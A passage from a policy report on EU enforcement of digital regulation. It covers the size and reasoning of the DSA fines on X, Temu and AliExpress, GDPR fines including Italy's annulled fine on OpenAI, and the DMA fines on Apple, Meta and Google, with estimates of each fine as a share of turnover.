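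The Commission would then have to meet the conditions in *bpost*, and the hardest may be showing that the two laws have different objectives. The AI Act regulates the safety of a product and the DSA regulates an online service, but both require companies to reduce what they call systemic risks. The European Commission's *Report on application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (DSA)* (2025) describes the DSA and other EU laws as largely complementary, which is the position the Commission would need to defend. OpenAI could reply that, under Recital 118, compliance with the DSA is normally enough to satisfy the corresponding duties in the AI Act, so the two sets of duties seem to have much the same purpose.

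Coordination should be easier because the Commission enforces both laws. Under the preamble to the July 2026 amendments, the responsible officials are to exchange views and take into account any final fine on the same provider for the same conduct. But they may use information from a case under one law in a case under the other only if the company agrees. These instructions cover AI systems, not models, so for a fine under Article 101 the Commission would have to follow the *bpost* conditions without such detailed guidance.

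The protection may also take effect late. A fine is not final while an appeal is pending, so the Commission could impose a second fine before the courts had ruled on the first. In *bpost*, the competition authority acted more than three years before the ruling that annulled the regulator's fine. A company might therefore have to contest both fines for years before it could use the outcome of one case to challenge the other fine.

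Two fines under the AI Act alone would be harder to justify. The *bpost* conditions allow double punishment only under different legislation, so the Commission probably could not fine a developer once for its model and again for its chatbot on identical facts. It could impose both fines if the breaches were separate, such as failing to secure the model's weights and failing to label the chatbot's images.

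The highest combined ceiling for a single failure is 13 percent of turnover, made up of 7 percent under the AI Act and 6 percent under the DSA. It would apply if a prohibited AI practice took place on a very large platform. Grok is the obvious candidate because it is both an AI system and part of X, and both ceilings would apply if its safeguards against sexual images of real people proved inadequate. Both fines would then be based on the same inadequate safeguards, so the company would have a strong claim to a reduced total. For conduct before the AI Act's ban took effect, the Commission would have to rely mainly on the DSA.

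## How large the DSA fines have been

The Commission has imposed three known fines under the DSA: €120 million on X in December 2025, €200 million on the online marketplace Temu in May 2026, and €550 million on its rival AliExpress in July 2026. The Temu and AliExpress fines were each about 0.4 percent of the parent group's annual turnover, roughly a fifteenth of the ceiling. X's fine was the smallest in euros but was about 4 percent of X's own turnover.

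| Company | Proceedings opened | Preliminary findings | Decision | Time from opening to decision | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 18 December 2023 | 12 July 2024 | 5 December 2025 | Almost 24 months | €120 million |
| Temu | 31 October 2024 | July 2025 | 28 May 2026 | 19 months | €200 million |
| AliExpress | 14 March 2024 | June 2025 | 20 July 2026 | 28 months | €550 million |

### X's three breaches

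Before Musk bought Twitter, a blue checkmark meant that the company had confirmed who was behind an account. X began giving the mark to paying subscribers but kept its appearance and the word "verified". According to Fabbri, X's staff spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds reviewing each application, and X also ranked subscribers' replies higher. To find out what the mark now meant, a user had to go through three clicks, a pop-up window and a separate help page. The Commission found that X was deceiving its users, which Article 25 of the DSA prohibits.

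The second breach concerned X's advertising archive. A very large platform must keep a public, searchable archive of the advertisements it has shown, including who paid for them and whom they targeted. Users had to specify a country, an advertiser and a period to search X's archive, so they could not use it to discover campaigns by advertisers they didn't already know. Each search took 3 minutes and 20 seconds, even if it found nothing, because the tool made the browser check for a result 100 times at two-second intervals. A French research institute looked for advertisements that X had shown to a sample of French users and found only 58 percent of them in the archive.

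X also obstructed researchers, who have a right under the DSA to public data from very large platforms if they study systemic risks in the EU. It closed Twitter's academic access programme in 2023 and approved no application under the DSA before 26 January 2024. By May 2024 it had rejected 95.8 percent of applications, some only because the applicant worked outside the EU. Its terms of service also banned scraping, the automated collection of public posts.

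### How the Commission explained the €120 million

The Commission fined X €45 million for the checkmarks, €35 million for the advertising archive and €40 million for restricting researchers' access to data.

In its decision, the European Commission called the checkmark breach "particularly serious" because the DSA expressly prohibits deceptive design and the breach directly harmed users. It called the other two breaches "at least serious" because they directly harmed researchers and regulators but harmed users only indirectly. All three had lasted at least 27 months, which the Commission classed as medium duration.

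The Commission also considered X's reach, about 109 million monthly users in the EU at the time of the preliminary findings. It wrote that the fine had to reflect what X might have gained from the breaches, such as subscription fees, extra advertising sales and the fees it charged researchers, but it put no figure on any of these gains. It found no aggravating circumstances, and it counted in X's favour that the DSA was new and that this was the first decision of its kind.

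These reasons explain why the checkmark fine was the largest of the three, but not how the Commission arrived at a total of €120 million. The Commission gave no starting amount and did not say how much it had deducted for the law's newness. It also did not explain the €5 million difference between the other two fines. One reason may be that shutting out researchers also made it harder to supervise how X manages systemic risks.

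Officials said they had not based the fine on X's turnover, and *EU hits X with €120 million fine over breaking digital rules* (Ford, 2025) quotes Virkkunen as saying, "We are not here to impose the highest fines." Yet in the decision the Commission also argues that a fine on a business as large as the one Musk controls must be "significant" to deter it. The two statements are compatible if the Commission considered Musk's wealth in general terms without calculating a percentage, but that makes the amount even harder to check.

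### X's objections and its court case

During the investigation, X argued that the DSA's rules were vague, that the Commission had provided no useful guidance and that there were no earlier cases to follow. It said that it had acted in good faith and that the Commission should not fine it because the law was so new. The Commission replied that companies must comply with a law from the day it applies. It accepted the law's newness as a reason to lower the fine but not to waive it.

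X also objected that the Commission had called its breaches serious without measuring their effects, and pointed out that user numbers could count against any very large platform. The Commission answered that seriousness is qualitative rather than quantitative, and that X had more than twice the number of users required for designation. That answer is reasonable, but it does not show how much a larger audience adds to a fine.

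The General Court registered three cases against the decision on 16 February 2026. Brandstätter and Crofts report in *X challenges €120m Digital Services Act fine at EU court* (2026) that X's Irish subsidiary and X Holdings brought one together, while X.AI Holdings and Musk each brought their own. ADF International, a conservative Christian legal group, says in its press release *X challenges €120m fine under EU censorship law at top European court* (2026) that it supports X's challenge.

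Besides disputing its liability as a parent company, X.AI Holdings makes three kinds of argument, as the summary on EUR-Lex shows:

- The Commission read all three of the DSA's provisions too broadly, and in the checkmark case it ignored the law's aim of promoting free speech.
- The Commission did not properly notify X.AI Holdings of its objections, relied on evidence it had not disclosed and withheld part of the file.
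- The Commission gave inadequate reasons for the fine, used the wrong parameters to calculate it and made no allowance for the novelty of the alleged breaches.

The complaint about inadequate reasons matters most for other companies. If the General Court agreed with it, the Commission would have to explain its reasoning in more detail in every later DSA decision. Heise online reports that X said the case could set a precedent for "penalty calculation". The complaint about novelty looks weaker, because the Commission expressly treated the newness of the law as a mitigating factor. X.AI Holdings would have to show that the Commission gave this factor too little weight, which is difficult when nobody outside the Commission knows how much weight it gave.

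The court does not appear to have ruled yet, and cases about large Commission fines often take several years. Although the companies went to court, they still had to pay the €120 million provisionally or provide a financial guarantee for it within three months of the Commission's decision.

### The American response

The evening before the Commission announced the fine, US Vice President JD Vance said the EU should support free speech instead of "attacking American companies over garbage". Brendan Carr, who chairs the US communications regulator, called the fine a tax on Americans to subsidise Europe. Ford adds that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had pressed the EU a week earlier to rethink its digital rules if it wanted lower steel tariffs.

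*EU Decision Behind €120m Fine on Musk’s X Released by US Lawmakers* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that two weeks after the fine, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and four disinformation researchers. Musk had already threatened a response against the people responsible for the fine.

Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee obtained the decision by subpoena and published it in January 2026. The following month, the committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* described the DSA as the culmination of a ten-year European effort to silence political opposition. The committee's Republicans had also called the reasons for the fine "weak and a pretext for censorship", according to Tech Policy Press' *How the House Judiciary GOP Misread Europe’s €120 Million X Decision*.

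The decision gives little support to the charge of censorship, because none of the three breaches concerned what users may post and X could correct all of them without removing any posts. A more defensible complaint is that the DSA gives the Commission wide discretion over platforms where people discuss politics. The Commission is still investigating how X handles illegal content and disinformation, and a fine in that case would raise the free speech question much more directly.

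The Commission made its position harder to defend by not publishing the decision before it appeared in Washington. The head of EU DisinfoLab, a group that studies disinformation, told Jahangir and Hendrix that his organisation had requested the text three weeks before then. A Commission spokesman replied that it publishes all its decisions but must first protect confidential information. It published this one in May 2026, more than five months after adopting it, according to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026).

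### What X did afterwards

X's only change to its checkmarks before the decision was a banner explaining what they meant. X showed it from May to September 2025 and said it had received over 90 million views. The Commission did not consider this enough, because X showed the banner only once to each user who logged in and later withdrew it. X had not materially changed its advertising archive.

The day after the fine, X closed the Commission's advertising account. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, accused the Commission of misusing an advertising tool to make a link in its post about the fine look like a video.

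The European Commission also suggested that X could fix the problems by not calling accounts "verified" unless it had really checked them, letting people search the archive by an advertisement's content, and no longer rejecting researchers because of where they work. X's deadlines for presenting its plans and correcting the checkmarks fell in spring 2026. It is unclear whether X met them to the Commission's satisfaction.

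### Temu's risk assessment

The European Commission fined Temu, a Chinese-owned marketplace for cheap goods, €200 million for a poor risk assessment. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu's 2024 assessment relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about Temu itself, and seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products.

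The Commission tested this by having an independent organisation buy goods on Temu. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests. Many of the baby toys were dangerous because they contained too much of certain chemicals or had parts that could come off and choke a child. Temu had also not properly examined whether its recommendations and its payments to influencers helped spread such products.

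The fine was for not examining a danger properly, and the Commission did not have to prove that any toy had injured a child. The case suggests that a generic risk assessment, or one that ignores easily available evidence, could also be enough for a fine under the AI Act, even before anything goes badly wrong.

The Commission explained the amount of Temu's fine only by citing the nature of the breach, its gravity in terms of the number of users affected, and its duration. Temu told the Financial Times that the fine was "disproportionate", according to Shopifreaks' *European Commission fines Temu $232M under Digital Services Act* (2026).

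Temu nevertheless cooperated on the remedy. It had until 28 August 2026 to submit an action plan, and the Commission backed the plan on 26 October, as Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026) reports. That was five months after the fine. Whether fewer dangerous toys reach EU customers will depend on how Temu carries out the plan, and repeating the test purchases would be a good way to find out.

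### AliExpress and the record fine

AliExpress belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba and had 193 million users in Europe in 2025. Its breach went further than Temu's because the Commission found that it had failed both to assess and to reduce the risk of illegal goods.

According to *AliExpress fine* (Stan, 2026), AliExpress had not checked whether it employed enough people to review suspect listings. It judged its moderation by a single flattering measure, although its own tests showed that counterfeit clothes, unsafe toys and dangerous cosmetics stayed online for weeks after someone flagged them. Sellers avoided stricter checks by listing products in the wrong category. AliExpress did not enforce its policy of penalising sellers who broke the rules, and its recommendation system promoted illegal products before moderators removed them.

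AliExpress called the fine disproportionate. Jahangir (2026) reports in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* that the company told one journalist on the day of the decision that it was reviewing its options. Oelofse (2026) writes in *AliExpress hit with record EU fine* that it planned to appeal. Lewis Silkin (2026) adds in *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* that the company thought the fine did not reflect the improvements and voluntary commitments it had already made.

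In June 2025 the Commission made binding a set of commitments that AliExpress had offered on matters such as advertising transparency, checks on traders and researchers' access to data. On the same day it issued the preliminary findings that led to the fine, so AliExpress knew that the commitments had not settled the whole case. They may have spared it further fines on the matters they covered, but they could hardly excuse it from enforcing its own penalties against sellers.

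AliExpress had until 20 October 2026 to submit an action plan, according to MLex's *AliExpress gets record €550m EU fine for failures on illegal, counterfeit goods* (2026). If it met that deadline and the Commission follows the same timetable as for Temu, a decision on the plan is due around 20 December.

### The fines as a share of turnover

The Commission has not disclosed the turnover it used in any of the three cases, and the released text of the X decision has the figures blacked out. Company accounts and press reports still allow rough estimates.

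For X, Agence Europe's *European Commission imposes €120 million fine on X, Elon Musk’s social network* gives an annual revenue of almost €3 billion and remarks that the fine may seem a small price to pay. Compared with the ceiling, however, it was not especially small:

6% × €3 billion = €180 million

€120 million ÷ €180 million ≈ 67%

The Commission applies the ceiling to each breach separately, so it may be fairer to compare the largest single fine, €45 million, with the €180 million ceiling, which gives 25 percent. The percentage would also be lower if the turnover included Musk's other businesses. SpaceX's revenue for 2024 was about $13 billion according to outside estimates, which would bring total turnover to around €15 billion.

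PDD Holdings, Temu's parent, had revenue of about 394 billion yuan (roughly €50 billion) in 2024. It does not publish Temu's worldwide revenue, but the Irish company that runs Temu in the EU reported about $1.7 billion. Alibaba's revenue was about 996 billion yuan (€129 billion) in the year to March 2025, of which about 132 billion yuan came from the division that includes AliExpress and several other foreign shopping sites.

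| Turnover counted | Approximate turnover | Fine as a share of turnover | 6% ceiling | Fine as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X alone | €3 billion | 4% | €180 million | 67% |
| X and SpaceX | €15 billion | 0.8% | €0.9 billion | 13% |
| Temu's Irish company | €1.6 billion | 13% | €94 million | More than 200% |
| PDD Holdings | €50 billion | 0.4% | €3 billion | 7% |
| Alibaba's international shopping division | €17 billion | 3.2% | €1 billion | 54% |
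| Alibaba | €129 billion | 0.4% | €7.7 billion | 7% |

The figures for Temu and AliExpress are from the financial year before the one that legally counts, so the shares are approximate, but they still show how much depends on whether the whole group's turnover is counted. If only the turnover of Temu's Irish company counted, a fine of €200 million would have been unlawful unless that turnover more than doubled in 2025. The Commission almost certainly used a wider figure, which the DSA's definition of turnover allows.

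The fines for Temu and AliExpress were nearly the same share of their groups' turnover. Alibaba is about two and a half times as large as PDD, and its fine was nearly three times as large. The Commission may have considered group size, despite what officials said about X. But AliExpress also committed the broader breach, and two cases are too few to rule out a coincidence.

The Commission has therefore stayed far below the ceiling for the two companies with wealthy parent companies. X's fine is harder to judge because it was large relative to the social network's €3 billion in revenue but small if SpaceX is counted as part of the same business.

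### The missing fining guidelines

The European Commission does not appear to have published a method for calculating DSA fines. In its decision on X, it relied "by analogy" on methods from EU competition law. It added that, without guidelines, it meets its duty to give reasons if it clearly shows which factors it considered.

For ordinary competition cases, the Commission does have a published method, in guidelines from 2006. It works in steps:

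1. The Commission takes the company's annual sales of the products affected by the breach, normally within the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).
2. It takes up to 30 percent of those sales, depending on the gravity of the breach, and multiplies the result by the number of years the breach lasted.
3. For cartels, it adds a further 15 to 25 percent of one year's sales, so that even a short cartel is expensive.
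4. It raises the amount for aggravating circumstances, such as a repeat offence, and lowers it for mitigating ones.
5. It can raise the fine again to deter a very large company, and finally it applies the legal ceiling of 10 percent of worldwide turnover.

Suppose a company took part in a cartel for three years, its affected sales were €100 million a year and the Commission chose a rate of 16 percent for both steps. The fine before adjustments would be:

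€100 million × 16% × 3 + €100 million × 16% = €64 million

This formula does not transfer easily to the DSA. A price-fixing cartel affects specific sales, but X's advertising archive earns no money, and nobody can say how much revenue a careless risk assessment brings in. The Commission could perhaps have used X's EU subscription income from the checkmarks and AliExpress's income from illegal listings, if AliExpress knew the amount.

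Fines for breaking the procedural rules on mergers are a better comparison. The Commission has no guidelines for those fines either, and it cited several such cases in the X decision. In 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million for giving misleading information about its purchase of WhatsApp, and in 2019 it fined Canon €28 million for carrying out part of a takeover too early. Canon challenged its fine, arguing in part that the Commission had not explained the amount, and lost before the General Court in 2022. That precedent will make it hard for X.AI Holdings to win on the same point.

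### Discretion and predictability

The Commission has good reasons to decide DSA fines case by case for now. The breaches it has punished range from a misleading symbol to a marketplace with many unsafe toys, and a formula based on three decisions would probably not suit a fourth. In competition law, the Commission likewise fined cartels for almost 30 years before it issued its first fining guidelines in 1998.

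Secrecy about how fines are calculated can also help deterrence, because an uncertain fine is harder to budget for. If a platform knew that a bad risk assessment would cost exactly 0.4 percent of turnover, it could compare that with the cost of doing the work properly and choose the cheaper option.

That argument works only while companies believe a very large fine is possible. After three fines, a platform with a rich parent might reasonably expect to pay well under 1 percent of group turnover. The Commission's discretion then deters little, and companies still cannot tell how much a prompt correction or a voluntary commitment would save them. A published discount could have addressed AliExpress's complaint about its commitments.

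Discretion also makes it hard for the Commission to prove that politics did not influence a fine. When the US government threatens trade measures over a fine, some people will suspect that the Commission set it low to avoid a dispute, and others that it singled out an American company. The later and larger fines on two Chinese-owned marketplaces are evidence against the second suspicion, but without a method for setting fines, the Commission cannot refute either with figures.

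The Commission can issue guidelines and still keep its discretion. The 2006 guidelines give it a wide range of percentages and let it depart from the method if a case requires it. DSA guidelines could set a starting range for each type of breach and a typical reduction for companies that correct the problem early. The Commission will also have to decide whether to issue guidelines under the AI Act, since Article 101 contains no formula either.

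### Pending cases against TikTok and Meta

The Commission accused both TikTok and X of keeping inadequate advertising archives. On the day it fined X, it accepted TikTok's commitments to improve its archive instead of fining it, according to the German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur (2025). The Commission fined X €35 million for breaching the DSA article on these archives.

In November 2026 the Commission issued new preliminary findings against TikTok. The company could again offer commitments, but if the case ends in a fine, the turnover of its Chinese parent, ByteDance, would very probably count towards the maximum. ByteDance reportedly has revenue of more than $150 billion a year, which would put the ceiling above $9 billion.

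On 3 December the Commission followed with preliminary findings against Meta over fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that users in the EU had seen millions of such advertisements billions of times. Many used AI-generated images of public figures who appeared to have grown rich from an investment. Meta allegedly did too little to detect the fake accounts behind them and gave users inadequate ways to report them.

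If the Commission confirms these findings, several factors it used against X would point to a higher fine for Meta. Users lose money directly, Meta's audience is more than twice the size of X's, and Meta may have profited by selling the advertisements. The Commission also suspects that Meta left the risk largely unaddressed through four annual risk assessments, so the breach could have lasted more than three years. The DSA's newness lowered X's fine but should count for less by the time of any decision against Meta.

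Meta's turnover in 2025 was about $201 billion. The table shows what different shares of it would mean.

| Basis for the fine | Share of turnover | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| The share of group turnover that Temu and AliExpress paid | 0.4% | $0.8 billion |
| The share of its own turnover that X paid | 4% | $8 billion |
| The DSA ceiling | 6% | $12 billion |

A fine of $0.8 billion would be the largest yet under the DSA, but it would suggest that the Commission treats 0.4 percent as normal even for a long and harmful breach. A fine of several billion would show that the Commission is willing to use the upper part of the range, and Washington would almost certainly react more strongly than it did to the fine on X.

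The Commission took 10 to 17 months to go from preliminary findings to a decision in the three completed cases. At that pace, it would decide on Meta between October 2027 and May 2028, using Meta's turnover for 2026 or 2027.

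## What fines under the GDPR and the DMA have achieved

National authorities have enforced the GDPR since May 2018, and the Commission has enforced the DMA's main duties since March 2024. The largest fines under both laws have rarely exceeded 1 percent of worldwide turnover. Where companies changed their conduct, an order, a ban or the threat of further payments usually explains the change better than the fine does. By April 2026, companies had paid only about half a percent of the total fined in Ireland, where many large American technology companies have their EU headquarters.

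### The largest GDPR fines

The GDPR sets two ceilings for fines, each a percentage of a company's worldwide annual turnover or a fixed amount, whichever is higher. The ceiling is 4 percent or €20 million for breaching the law's basic principles, people's rights or the rules on sending data outside the EU, and for disobeying an authority's order. It is 2 percent or €10 million for breaching more organisational duties, such as keeping records and reporting data breaches on time.

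Ireland's Data Protection Commission imposed the record fine, €1.2 billion, on Meta in May 2023 for sending Europeans' Facebook data to the United States without enough protection against surveillance there. It fined TikTok €530 million in April 2025, mainly because staff in China could access Europeans' data. In November 2026 Italy's authority, the Garante, announced an €805 million fine on Meta in a notice titled *Facebook*.

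The turnover figures below are approximate and cover the whole group in the year before the decision. ByteDance, TikTok's parent, does not publish its accounts, so its figure comes from press reports.

| Company fined | Year and country | Fine | Group turnover | Share of turnover | Share of the 4% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 2023, Ireland | €1.2 billion | €111 billion | 1.1% | 27% |
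| Meta | 2026, Italy | €805 million | €178 billion | 0.5% | 11% |
| Amazon | 2021, Luxembourg | €746 million | €338 billion | 0.2% | 6% |
| TikTok | 2025, Ireland | €530 million | €143 billion | 0.4% | 9% |
| Meta (Instagram) | 2022, Ireland | €405 million | €100 billion | 0.4% | 10% |
| Google | 2026, Ireland | €403 million | €356 billion | 0.1% | 3% |

The largest GDPR fine, imposed on Meta in 2023, resulted from the European Data Protection Board's intervention. The DPC had not planned to fine Meta, but other national authorities objected, and the Board, which settles such disputes, instructed the DPC to start its calculation at between 20 and 100 percent of the legal maximum. The DPC's final figure was near the bottom of that range.

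The DPC also ordered Meta to stop the transfers within about five months. Before the deadline, the EU and the United States agreed on a new legal basis for them, which ended the dispute. Meta kept sending the data, and neither the fine nor the order forced it to change its practices.

### Unpaid fines in Ireland

The Data Protection Commission publishes a table of all its fines and their status. By 20 April 2026 it had imposed €4.04 billion in fines and collected about €20 million. One €17 million fine on Meta made up roughly 85 percent of the money collected. Most of the other payers were public bodies, banks and small organisations, including a credit union that paid €5,000.

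The table has 13 entries for Meta, WhatsApp, TikTok, LinkedIn and Twitter. Eleven of them, worth €4.02 billion, were under appeal, including all the fines above €17 million. The oldest of the 11 was a €225 million fine on WhatsApp from August 2021.

The total that Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has collected in fines has hardly changed for years. By the end of October 2024, it had collected €19.9 million of the €3.26 billion it had imposed, according to The Irish Times' *Data watchdog collects only €19.9m out of €3.26bn in fines* (2024). Over the following 18 months, it imposed nearly €800 million more and collected less than €200,000. By September 2026, it had imposed about €4.5 billion and still collected only about €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

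This is because, under Irish law, a DPC fine becomes payable only when a court confirms it, and the DPC cannot collect it during an appeal. A company therefore has a financial reason to appeal even if it expects to lose. If it can earn 3 percent a year on €1.2 billion, each year of delay is worth €36 million, unless the court adds interest.

Unlike an appeal against a GDPR fine in Ireland, a court challenge to a European Commission decision does not suspend it under the EU treaties. X therefore had to pay its DSA fine or provide a guarantee while it challenged the fine. The same rule would apply to a fine on a model provider under Article 101 of the AI Act, so Ireland's collection rate is a poor guide to what the Commission could collect from AI developers.

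Delay before a decision may matter as much as delay after it. The DPC opened an inquiry into Google's use of location data in 2020 and fined the company in September 2026. The breaches took place between May 2018 and February 2020 (Duball, *Ireland's DPC fines Google 403M euros to close 2020 location data inquiry*). Google had already changed several of its practices by the time it was fined (The Irish Times, *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs*, 2026). The investigation may have prompted those changes, but the fine came too late to do so. Google challenged the fine in court in November, so it does not have to pay for now (The Irish Times, *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data*, 2026).

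### How appeals have ended elsewhere

No appeal against one of Ireland's largest fines has ended, so the outcomes come from other countries, and they vary widely:

- France's highest administrative court upheld a €50 million fine on Google in June 2020, 17 months after the decision.
- A court in Bonn cut a fine on the German telecoms company 1&1 from €9.55 million to €900,000 in November 2020.
- An Austrian court annulled an €18 million fine on the national postal company in the same year.
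- Luxembourg's Administrative Tribunal upheld the €746 million fine on Amazon in March 2025, a first-instance ruling that was open to appeal.

These are prominent cases, not a representative sample, so they do not give a success rate, but they show that procedure can matter as much as the breach. The Austrian court annulled the fine because the authority had not attributed the breach to a particular person, a requirement that *Deutsche Wohnen* later removed. The fine on OpenAI also failed for a procedural reason.

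### Italy's fine on OpenAI

On 20 March 2023 a software bug in ChatGPT exposed some users' data. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there. On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI met a list of conditions, including an information campaign in the Italian media. ChatGPT returned to Italy at the end of April.

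The fine came much later. In its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), which it announced that December, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in three parts:

- €9 million for launching ChatGPT without having shown a legal basis for training on personal data, without informing people properly and without checking users' ages;
- €5.68 million for not running the information campaign as ordered;
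- €320,000 for not reporting the data breach to the Garante.

OpenAI argued that it was a small research organisation that had not foreseen ChatGPT's success, and that the breaches had lasted only four months. The Garante replied that a company must comply with data protection law before it processes data, not once its product becomes popular. It gave OpenAI no credit for the short duration, because the breaches had ended only when the Garante intervened. But it lowered the fine for improvements OpenAI had made since, such as a clearer privacy notice and age checks.

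The relevant turnover was that of 2023, about $1.03 billion or €948 million. The fine was thus 1.58 percent of turnover, a larger share than any in the table above, and about 40 percent of the 4 percent ceiling:

4% × €948 million ≈ €38 million

€15 million ÷ €38 million ≈ 40%

OpenAI could have closed the case by paying half the fine within 60 days, but it went to court. In March 2025 a court in Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount, and on 18 March 2026 the same court annulled the whole decision.

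The judge reasoned that the Garante no longer had the power to decide the case (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with an establishment in the EU answers mainly to the authority of the country where that establishment is. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act against it. On 15 February 2024 the DPC recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment. The Garante had opened its sanctions case three weeks earlier but had not yet decided it.

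The Garante had sent Ireland the breaches that were still continuing and kept those that had ended. The judge found no legal basis for this division and relied on an opinion of the European Data Protection Board, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority. She also thought a company should not have to wait for a ruling on whether its breach had ended to find out which authority was in charge.

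The judge upheld the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, so she did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR or whether the €15 million fine was too high. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written a day after the ruling, wrongly described it as overturning the substance of the decision.

*Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, criticises the judgment because it may leave no authority responsible for the launch period. The power of Ireland's DPC comes from the Irish subsidiary, but the conduct ended before the DPC recognised that subsidiary. About a dozen European authorities are investigating the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which could, on the court's reasoning, defeat all their cases by opening an EU office before they decide. The criticism is persuasive about this incentive, but it is less certain that Ireland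 could not act, because the judge assumed that it could and no court has ruled on the question. The DPC's table of April 2026 lists no fine on OpenAI.

A model provider could not use this defence under the AI Act, because only the Commission supervises general-purpose models, and opening or moving an office would not change that.

The case is also a rare chance to compare the effects of a ban and a fine on the same AI developer. After the ban, OpenAI changed its privacy notice, introduced age checks and gave people who did not use ChatGPT a way to object to training on their data, most of it within weeks. The fine came 19 months later, and OpenAI never had to pay it. Losing access to a whole country while other European authorities were watching evidently motivated OpenAI more than the fine did. The demands were also fairly easy to meet, and OpenAI might have resisted for longer if the Garante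 had told it to retrain its models.

Italy's Garante has since fined other chatbot companies. In 2025 it fined Luka, which develops the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million. In July 2026 it fined the company behind Character.AI €158,000 for shortcomings that included its protection of minors, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*.

### The DMA's ceilings and fines

The DMA's ceiling of 10 percent of worldwide turnover rises to 20 percent if a gatekeeper repeats the same or a similar breach in the same service within eight years. A gatekeeper that withholds information can be fined up to 1 percent of turnover. If the Commission finds three breaches within eight years, it can also consider structural remedies, such as making the company sell part of its business.

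The Commission imposed its first DMA fines, on Apple and Meta, on 23 April 2025. On 23 July 2026 it fined Google €890 million for favouring its own services in search results and restricting developers in its Play app store (Stanciuc, *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty*, 2026).

| Company | Fine | Group turnover in the previous year | Share of turnover | Share of the 10% ceiling |
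|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | €500 million | €361 billion | 0.14% | 1.4% |
| Meta | €200 million | €152 billion | 0.13% | 1.3% |
| Google | €890 million | €356 billion | 0.25% | 2.5% |

The DMA's ceiling is well above the DSA's, yet its fines have been smaller as a share of group turnover than the DSA fines on Temu and AliExpress. The Commission may have wanted to establish the DMA's duties in its first cases before punishing companies heavily for breaking them. Another possible explanation is American pressure, which Digital Journal's *EU fines Google €890 million, risking U.S. fury* (2026) and Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026) both mention in their headlines. The Commission fined Google despite the tariff threat, but the threat may have reduced the amount.

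### Why Apple changed its App Store terms

The Commission fined Apple for restricting how app developers told customers about cheaper offers outside the App Store, and ordered it to lift the restrictions or face daily payments.

Apple announced new terms on 26 June 2025, as the 60-day deadline expired. Developers in the EU could now advertise and link to offers on their own websites or in other app stores. Apple kept charging for the resulting sales, through new fees that totaled about 12 to 20 percent for most developers. It appealed in July and said it had made the changes to avoid daily fines.

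The arithmetic supports that explanation. At the 5 percent limit, the payments for Apple could have reached:

€361 billion ÷ 365 × 5% ≈ €49.5 million a day

At the maximum rate for daily penalty payments, Apple would have owed more than the €500 million fine within 11 days. Apple had to pay the fine whether or not it complied with the order, but the threat of daily payments probably determined when it made the changes the order required.

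A Dutch competition case against Apple suggests that periodic penalties have to be large to work quickly. In January 2022 the Dutch competition authority began charging Apple €5 million a week, less than 0.1% of its weekly revenue, in a dispute over payment methods in dating apps. Apple let the penalties reach their limit of €50 million before it offered terms that the authority accepted that June.

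In March 2024 the Commission fined Apple €1.8 billion under competition law for similar restrictions on music streaming apps. Apple loosened its rules for those apps but kept restrictions on others, which led to the smaller DMA fine a year later.

Apple has also changed its conduct without a fine. On the day the Commission fined Apple, it closed a separate DMA case because the company had made it easier for iPhone users to choose another browser and remove Apple's own apps. That case suggests that an investigation can be enough to change a company's conduct if the change costs the company little.

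Companies can also respond to a law by withholding products. Apple has delayed several iPhone features in the EU and blamed the DMA. The headline of Euronews' *The EU's DMA* (2026) mentions delayed features alongside fines and "unclear benefits". It is disputed whether the law required the delays, since Apple also had an interest in making the DMA unpopular.

### Why Meta changed its advertising choices

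Meta's DMA case continued a dispute that began under the GDPR. In December 2022 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta €390 million for showing personalised advertisements on Facebook and Instagram without a valid legal basis, and gave it three months to comply. Meta then switched to another legal basis that also did not require users' consent.

In July 2023 the CJEU rejected that basis too, and Norway's data protection authority banned the practice there. Meta announced on 1 August that it would ask for consent. Two weeks later Norway began charging it about €90,000 a day, and in October the European Data Protection Board extended the ban to the whole European Economic Area. The fine had led Meta to change its legal argument, but getting it to change the service took a court ruling and a ban.

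In November 2023 Meta began offering users a choice between paying a monthly subscription and accepting personalised advertisements. The Commission opened a DMA case in March 2024 and told Meta in preliminary findings that July that this choice was probably unlawful, because users had no free version that relied on less of their data. In November 2024 Meta cut the subscription price by about 40 percent and added a free version with less personalised advertisements. The Commission fined Meta five months later, so the fine itself cannot explain these changes, though the prospect of one might.

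Meta's €200 million fine of April 2025 covered only the period before that change. The Commission doubted that the new version went far enough, and in June it threatened periodic payments that could have reached about €21 million a day. Ten days of these would have exceeded the fine. Meta still did not agree to a clearer choice between full and limited personalisation until December.

Apple responded to the threat of penalty payments within 60 days, but Meta took much longer. Meta may have thought the Commission was unwilling to start the payments while talks continued. It also had more to lose, since nearly all its revenue comes from advertising. Because the payments never began, it is impossible to say how much the threat contributed compared with the order and the negotiations.

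### Google and the longer record of competition fines

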